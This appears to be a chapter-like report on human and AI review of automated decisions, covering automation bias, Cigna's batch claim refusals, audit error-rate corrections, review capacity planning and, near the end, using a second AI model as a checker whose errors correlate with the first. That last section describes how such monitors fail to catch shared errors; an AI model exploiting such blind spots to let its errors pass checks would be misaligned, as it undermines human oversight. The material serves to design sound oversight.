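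A study of real recruitment found the opposite. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters could start with an AI-recommended list of candidates or go straight to their own search. Their own searches gave fairer results for gender than the AI's list alone, and the results were fairest when recruiters first assessed the AI's list and then searched for more candidates.

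The recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, whereas the European experiment showed gender and nationality. This may explain some of the difference, since a Danish recruiter had less opportunity to act on a preference for men.

Overriding the system more often is not necessarily fairer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It cites evidence that one subset of judges outperformed an algorithm, but also evidence that departures from recommendations may reflect racial bias.

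More specific warnings may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with AI recommendations plus information on how biased they were. This information made the decisions fairer. However, the researchers generated the bias levels at random, and a real parole board would need a reliable way to measure the bias in each recommendation.

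### 1.2 seconds per claim

Some reviews are too short for a reviewer's skill to matter. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled this for certain routine tests. Software called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of accepted reasons for the test. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to be refused. Former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

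Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

In one case, a Cigna doctor refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed the patient had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

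Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, used simple code-matching rather than AI, and paid the vast majority of claims automatically. It said refusals made this way were under 1% of all its claims and came after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said most patients owed nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. Becker's, a trade publication, reports that Cigna called the investigation "riddled with factual errors" and that two members had sued over the process a few days before the statement.

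Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but it doesn't include an alternative figure for the time doctors spent. The software's simplicity makes the doctors' role more important, because a list of codes can't take account of a particular patient's circumstances, which is the main thing a doctor could have added.

### Ben Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. He argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check legitimises flawed algorithms and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when the algorithms do harm.

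Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and reject it.

One answer is that bad oversight results from bad working conditions, which organisations can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. Reviewers need to know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, have the relevant information when they decide, and be able to override without hurting their careers. Another answer comes from studies such as the Danish one, in which human involvement improved the outcome. Neither answer refutes Green, since he asks agencies for this kind of evidence.

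Whether the promise of human review reduces errors depends on what an agency would do if it couldn't make that promise. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 errors a year and reviewers catch 300, leaving 700. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers prevent 300 errors. But if it would otherwise have kept an older process that made 500 errors a year, the promise of review has led to 200 more. Green's objection is most convincing in the second case, but a law that merely requires a reviewer applies equally to both. This is also why European and British regulators ask whether human involvement is meaningful.

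### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Blind review

The mammography experiments support hiding the system's answer at least until reviewers have recorded their own. Pesapane advises radiologists to form a reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection to adopt. This practice would also address the concern, raised in the Canadian peer review, that officers become less careful once a tool has approved someone.

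In blind review, reviewers lose the help of a system that is usually right. This hardly matters in an audit, since the purpose is to get an independent answer. In ordinary review, the person can answer first, then see the system's answer and reconsider any disagreement. Even in blind review, people can miss errors because they are rare. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had no reason to think a planted mammogram was special, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

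Explanations protect less reliably against automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that showing a system's confidence or teaching users how it reasons might reduce the bias.

#### Planted test cases

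Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. The system is mainly for training and monitoring, but planted cases may also make people better at finding real targets.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students looking for a letter among similar shapes. One in ten of the real images contained the target, and the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all did. In their eye-tracking experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. But in an earlier experiment, where people searched for two letters and the extra images all contained the same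 one, they got no better at finding the other.

An organisation can plant only errors it already knows about, and these may draw reviewers' attention towards familiar mistakes. This is a serious limit for random audits, which are partly meant to find unknown kinds of error.

Planted cases also take time that could be used elsewhere. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared having two people read every image with having one person read it and using the time saved for planted targets. In two small laboratory experiments, planting led participants to report more targets, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that it made participants better at telling targets from harmless shapes. With the more realistic images, false alarms rose along with correct detections. The researchers could not recommend a clinical trial.

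Planting errors is easier to justify when the aim is to measure reviewers. Past decisions overturned on appeal are a good source of errors, provided the files contain no trace of the appeal. Software must keep the planted cases from taking effect and leave them out of the system's error rate. About 80 planted errors are enough to measure a 70% catch rate to within ten percentage points.

#### Second reviewers

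In Wolfe's laboratory tests, adding a second searcher helped little, because when one missed a rare target, the other usually did too. Becker and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive, since another study found a benefit.

The second reader can also be a machine. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centres, with people settling disagreements between the two readers. Sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin. A machine reader might be less useful for auditing another AI system, because AI models tend to fail on the same questions.

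#### Minimum review times

A minimum review time would have ruled out 1.2-second reviews, but it can't make reviewers pay attention. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing people to respond more slowly was among several remedies that failed in Wolfe's tests. The only remedy that improved detection was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and this also raised false alarms. In some easier tasks, though, a delay prevents hasty button presses.

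Time records are more useful than a time limit because they can show that a review was too short to have been genuine. A long review was not necessarily thorough, though, since the reviewer may have taken a break.

#### Authority to overturn

Reviewers can correct errors only if they have the authority to change decisions, but the evidence that formal authority is enough is weak. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve claims, but they received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. The professionals in the European experiment could reject any recommendation but did not resist the discriminatory ones. Organisations also have to tell reviewers when to override decisions, and to stop rewarding them for speed alone.

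### Why a low overturn rate is ambiguous

Many organisations track the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. In each row below, reviewers change 100 of 10,000 decisions, an overturn rate of 1%, but the results differ greatly.

| Situation | Wrong decisions at the start | Errors corrected | Right decisions wrongly changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
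| Good system, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Excellent system, overzealous reviewers | 10 | 7 | 93 | 96 |

In the last row, the review makes things worse. Setting a target for overturns would not help, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions. Planted cases can distinguish the three situations if they include both correct and incorrect decisions.

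Another reason overturn rates on appeal are ambiguous is that few people appeal. After the Cigna report, the chair of a congressional committee wrote to the company citing figures in which about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, according to ProPublica. Those figures were not for PXDX. Suppose patients appeal 5% of an insurer's denials and win 80% of those appeals. If the appeal decisions are right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, because nobody has examined the 95% that patients did not appeal.

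### Correcting an audit for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the error rate that a random audit reports. Let p be the true error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly fault. The audit then reports:

m = pc + (1 − p)f

Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of errors but wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions. In an audit of 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong and reviewers catch 70 of them. They also fault 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. The reviewers therefore report 169 errors, a rate of 1.69%, and more than half of those are correct decisions.

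Solving for p gives the formula that Pinterest uses to correct its language model's labels:

p = (m − f)/(c − f)

Here that is (0.0169 − 0.01)/(0.7 − 0.01), or 0.0069/0.69, which is the true 1%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the catch rate, c, and the rate at which reviewers wrongly fault correct decisions, f. When errors are rare, f matters most. If the operator assumes that f is 0.5% instead of 1%, the corrected error rate is 1.71%. If it assumes 1.5%, the result is 0.28%. Assuming a catch rate of 60% or 80% instead of 70% has less effect, giving 1.17% or 0.87%. But f is hard to measure, because estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 decisions known to be correct.

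An expert can instead re-examine only the decisions that the reviewers faulted, which takes less work. In the example, there are 169 such files. Once the expert clears the 99 false alarms and confirms the 70 real errors, f drops out of the formula. The confirmed rate is 0.7%, and dividing it by the 70% catch rate gives 1%. This estimate is also more precise. If the operator knows c and f exactly, the 95% margin is about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the full formula.

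The catch rate still has to be measured under normal working conditions. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory but 70% in the clinic. An operator whose reviewers showed the same gap would estimate an error rate of 0.8% instead of 1% if it used the catch rate from a special test session.

The same adjustment applies when audits find no errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, 300 clean audits put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 427 clean audits.

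## Combining the triggers within a fixed number of reviews

An organisation with several triggers has to decide which ones get its reviewers' time first. For example, a health insurer's software might make 100,000 claims decisions a week, of which its staff can review 12,000. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Trigger | Cases | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | 2,000 | Before effect |
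| Large claim | 1,500 | Before effect |
| Sensitive class | 3,000 | Before effect if the software proposes a refusal, otherwise after |
| Counted twice | −500 | |
| Lowest confidence among the rest | 5,000 | Before effect for refusals, after effect for small payments |
| Random audit of the remainder | 1,000 | After effect |
| Total | 12,000 | |

The first three triggers produce 6,500 selections, but 500 cases meet two of them, such as a large claim that the software would refuse on medical grounds. Staff therefore review 6,000 different cases. They also review the 5,000 lowest-scoring of the other 94,000. That leaves 89,000 decisions, and staff audit 1,000 of these, or about 1.1%. The software selects the audit cases last because, if it drew them from all 100,000 decisions, about 110 of the 1,000 would be cases that staff were already going to review.

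Claims arrive one at a time, so the insurer can't wait until the end of the week to find the 5,000 lowest scores. It can instead set the confidence threshold at the score that about 5.3% of cases without another trigger fell below in recent weeks. Each case that passes every other rule then has a 1.12% chance of an audit.

A count of reviews also doesn't show how long each one takes. If a large claim takes five times as long to review as an ordinary one, the 1,500 large claims take as much time as 7,500 ordinary reviews, so a real plan should measure review capacity in hours.

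Whether a case waits for review depends on how a delay or an error would affect the patient. A wrong refusal can stop treatment, so refusals wait. A small payment can go out at once, because the insurer can recover it or accept the loss. Audited decisions take effect before review, since nearly all of them are right and a delay would penalise patients for being picked. The reviewer's screen should not show that the decision has already taken effect, because that would identify the case as an audit.

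### When there are too few reviewers

The insurer can't drop legally required reviews to make room for others. It sets its own limit for large claims and list of sensitive classes, and may change them when the cost rule or the review results justify it. But a supervisor should not be able to change them to shorten a long queue. In a busy week, the insurer can therefore cut only low-confidence reviews, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores.

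A supervisor will be more tempted to cut the random audit. No patient is waiting for it, and 1,000 audits find about 10 errors, while the 1,000 highest-scoring low-confidence reviews might find 125. However, if the insurer cut the audit to 100 cases and the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the audit would find no errors 13% of the time, and one or two errors would not look unusual. Queues also tend to grow after a change, such as a new policy or an epidemic, when confident errors are most likely. In Deng's fraud study, auditing too little increased the total work. The insurer should set a minimum number of audits that only someone outside the claims department can lower.

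Commercial software may not enforce such a minimum. Google Cloud's *Sampling rules* describes a tool that picks contact-centre conversations for human review. Each rule has a name, an on-off status, filters, a quantity (a number or a percentage) and a schedule. None of these settings gives one rule priority over another, so the customer must decide what happens when the rules together select more conversations than staff can review.

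Meta's cross-check programme shows what can happen to a trigger that gets only leftover review capacity. In 2022, the Oversight Board found that posts from listed users were guaranteed a review. An algorithm also selected posts by any user that Meta might be about to remove by mistake, but staff reviewed these only if they had time left. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta removed it or applied its original penalty without the second review. Staff found that 70–80% of the posts they did reach broke no rules. The rate may have been lower among the unreviewed posts, which had lower priority, but many of those removals were probably wrong.

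The Board told Meta to reduce its backlog without making the algorithm select fewer posts, and Meta agreed. An insurer could empty its queue by lowering its confidence threshold so that fewer decisions go to review. It would appear to have solved its backlog, but more errors would take effect.

Every trigger therefore needs a written default for cases that nobody reviews in time. The insurer might approve urgent treatment, pay small claims and review them later, and hold other refusals until someone reviews them, telling the patients why. No refusal should take effect merely because the reviewers were busy. If the compulsory cases grew from 6,000 to more than 11,000, they would displace all the low-confidence reviews and then start to displace the audit, so the insurer would have to hire more staff or accept longer waits.

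### What to record

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Every trigger the case met | Large claim, low confidence | Separates results by trigger |
| Selection probability | 1 for compulsory cases, 0.0112 for audits | Weights the results |
| System's answer | Refuse, score 0.97, software version 4.2 | Links errors to scores and updates |
| Reviewer's answer | Approve, given before seeing the system's | Shows real disagreement |
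| Time | Claim arrived Monday, review took seven minutes on Thursday | Reveals queues and rushed reviews |
| Outcome | Paid in full, no appeal | Shows what happened to the patient |

The software should record all of a case's triggers, not only the first. If it records a large, low-confidence claim only as "large claim", the insurer can't tell whether the claim would still get a review if the size limit were higher. The software should also keep the system's answer and the selection probability for each of the 88,000 decisions that nobody reviewed, because the audit results apply to those decisions.

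These records prevent a common mistake, which is to combine all reviews into one error rate. Assume that reviewers recognise every error:

| Trigger | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, large and sensitive | 6,000 | 120 | 2% | 120 |
| Lowest confidence | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Random audit | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 890 |
| All | 12,000 | 1,130 | 9.4% | 2,010 |

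The system is wrong on about 2% of its 100,000 decisions, not 9.4%. The combined rate can also improve when the service gets worse. Suppose a staff shortage makes the insurer drop the 2,000 highest-scoring low-confidence reviews, in which reviewers would have found 250 errors. The combined rate falls from 9.4% to 8.8%, while the number of errors that take effect rises from 880 to 1,130.

### What an audit finding should set off

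In a hypothetical weekly audit, four of the ten errors are wrongly refused claims on a clinic group's new form. The software misreads the treatment date and treats the patient as uninsured at the time.

The insurer first pays the four claims and tells the patients, who may have believed the refusals. It then looks for other errors. Each audited decision represents 89 decisions, so the four errors suggest about 356 similar ones that week, though the 95% interval runs from roughly 100 to 900. Staff should search for every claim submitted on the new form since the clinics introduced it, including those the software approved. They should not count the errors they find this way in the audit's error rate.

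Next, the insurer changes the triggers. Raising the confidence threshold helps if the errors scored just above it. If the misread forms scored 0.98 and the threshold is 0.90, a threshold high enough to catch them would also send thousands of sound claims to review. Making the new form a sensitive class is more precise, and the insurer can remove the class once engineers have fixed the software and a sample of new claims has no errors.

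Suspending automation is the right response when nobody can tell which decisions are affected, or when another error could do serious harm. But sending all 100,000 weekly decisions to staff who can review 12,000 a week would give them more than eight weeks of work every week. The insurer could instead suspend automation only for refusals, or only for one type of claim.

The condition for suspending automated decisions should be set in advance. If the true error rate is 1%, a weekly audit of 1,000 decisions would find 20 or more errors about once in 300 weeks. If the rate doubled, the audit would find that many in about half of all weeks. A limit of 20 errors therefore rarely causes a false alarm and usually detects a doubling within two or three weeks. A single error that endangers a patient should start an investigation whatever the total.

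Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the findings. IRCC planned to produce weekly quality statistics for its work permit tool and to run targeted reviews if irregularities suggested abuse of the programme. It named the branch that would propose remedies.

Some suspensions become permanent. Sweden's social insurance agency used a risk model to choose which parental benefit claims to investigate. It stopped using the model while the data protection authority, IMY, was still inspecting it. Computer Weekly quotes IMY as saying that the agency "does not currently plan to resume" the risk profile. IMY closed the case with its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

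### How two organisations respond to errors

#### Britain's Child Benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, dropped a check because it lacked the staff to do it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a campaign to find parents who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. Officials matched claims against airline records, then suspended payments and asked families to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC says that staff, not software, made each suspension, but the case is still an example of an organisation acting on computer matches without enough review.

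In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked at payroll records before contacting anyone, and removed 12% of the matches because the parent was still working in the UK. For the full campaign in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. No senior official was responsible for the campaign, and nobody formally assessed the risk of this change.

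By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It realised something was wrong when phone calls increased, though its count of complaints had not risen. At the end of the month, it stopped opening new cases, trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check and applied that check to every open case. By mid-November, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

Those 5,327 were 22% of all suspensions. If the early suspensions were like the rest, checking payroll records for 50 of them at random would have found about 11 such parents, weeks before the phone calls did.

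HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week and a quality check on each one. It now gave families a month to reply before any suspension. This is a good model for restarting automation, because an error at that stage affects dozens of people rather than thousands.

HMRC's results also show how a changing mix of cases can distort a statistic. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gives the share of closed cases in which the claimant was ineligible:

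| End of month | Cases closed | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

HMRC confirmed most eligible families within weeks but closed most ineligible cases in January and February, so the 8% in November mainly reflected which cases it had finished. Marks also reports that almost half of the closed cases in the restarted campaign were ineligible, and presents this as evidence that the campaign works. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 new cases by then, so that share could change just as much.

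#### Medicare's deadlines for insurers

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) audits the private insurers that run Medicare plans and requires them to search for other people affected by a breach. Under CMS's *Routine Program Audit Process Overview* (2025), an insurer first submits a complete list of the relevant cases, and the auditors choose a sample from it. If they find a breach, the insurer has two business days from their request to explain the root cause, then 10 business days from a further request to identify everyone affected since the start of the audit period. If it can't, CMS reports that the breach affected an unknown number of people.

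Finding the cause first makes sense because the insurer can't tell which cases to search for without it. CMS also expects insurers to revise their explanation if the search reveals something new.

The formal correction comes much later. CMS issues a draft report about 60 days after the fieldwork, the insurer comments, CMS issues the final report, and the insurer then has 30 days to submit a correction plan. This takes about four months, during which the illustrative insurer would make 1.7 million decisions. An organisation that copies this procedure should stop the errors as soon as it knows the cause. It also needs a separate random audit, because CMS picks its samples to find problems.

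### A second AI system as reviewer

A second AI system could check all 89,000 confident decisions, which people don't have time to do. If the two systems disagreed, the case would go to a person. But if both made the same mistake, their agreement would look like confirmation.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two systems' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. For yes-or-no decisions, the share that both get wrong is:

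p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from correlated errors. The insurer's system is wrong on 890, or 1%, of its confident decisions. The table applies the formula to several possible second systems. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages from one of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the first for pairs of models from the same family and the second for pairs from different families.

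| Second system | Errors it catches | Errors both make | Right decisions it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrong, independent errors | 881 | 9 | 881 |
| 1% wrong, correlation 0.26 | 652 | 238 | 652 |
| 1% wrong, correlation 0.36 | 564 | 326 | 564 |
| 5% wrong, correlation 0.36 | 151 | 739 | 3,711 |

Disagreement with an accurate second system is a very good trigger, even when the two systems' errors are correlated. In the third row, people would review 1,128 disagreements and find 564 errors, while 1,000 random audits would find 10. But another 326 errors would still take effect because both systems agreed on them. A less accurate second system is nearly useless, because people would review 3,862 disagreements to find 151 errors.

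#### How often models share errors

Most evidence suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

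Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the design effect formula the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, so agreement on a routine claim is probably more reliable.

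Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap, specialised judging models and general language models made mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

Other results are more favourable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of AI agents' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The models tended to make different kinds of error. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory.

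In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one. This was a small study by a single author.

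Gorbett and colleagues also conclude that accuracy matters more than using models from different families. In the test that produced the two correlations, pairs from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families on 8.9%. Those models were wrong far more than 1% of the time, so much of the overlap was due to chance. In the insurer's case, almost all of the overlap comes from correlation, and the lower correlation would reduce shared errors by about a quarter. Neither correlation may apply to insurance claims, so the insurer has to measure the correlation between its own two systems.

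#### AI review at Meta

Meta is already replacing human reviewers with AI, which was doing half of the company's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), an AI system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests, and people still make decisions such as final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts.

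*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian investigation in which employees describe the result as a mess. They say the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Meta replies that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average dominated by easy cases can improve while moderation in a smaller language gets worse. Separate error rates for each language, measured through random audits by people who speak it, would help settle the dispute.

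#### What the insurer could replace

The insurer can't use AI for reviews that the law reserves for a person. It should also have people do the random audit, which is its only way to find errors that both systems make.

It would be better to cut low-confidence reviews first. In the third row of the table, the second system produced 1,128 disagreements. The insurer could make room for them by dropping the 1,128 low-confidence reviews with the highest confidence scores. If 12.5% of the dropped cases contained errors, it would miss about 141 errors but find 564 among the disagreements.

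Before relying on those figures, it should run the second system on cases that people have already audited. Thirteen weeks of audits would contain about 130 known errors, enough to estimate the share of errors the second system catches, give or take about eight percentage points.
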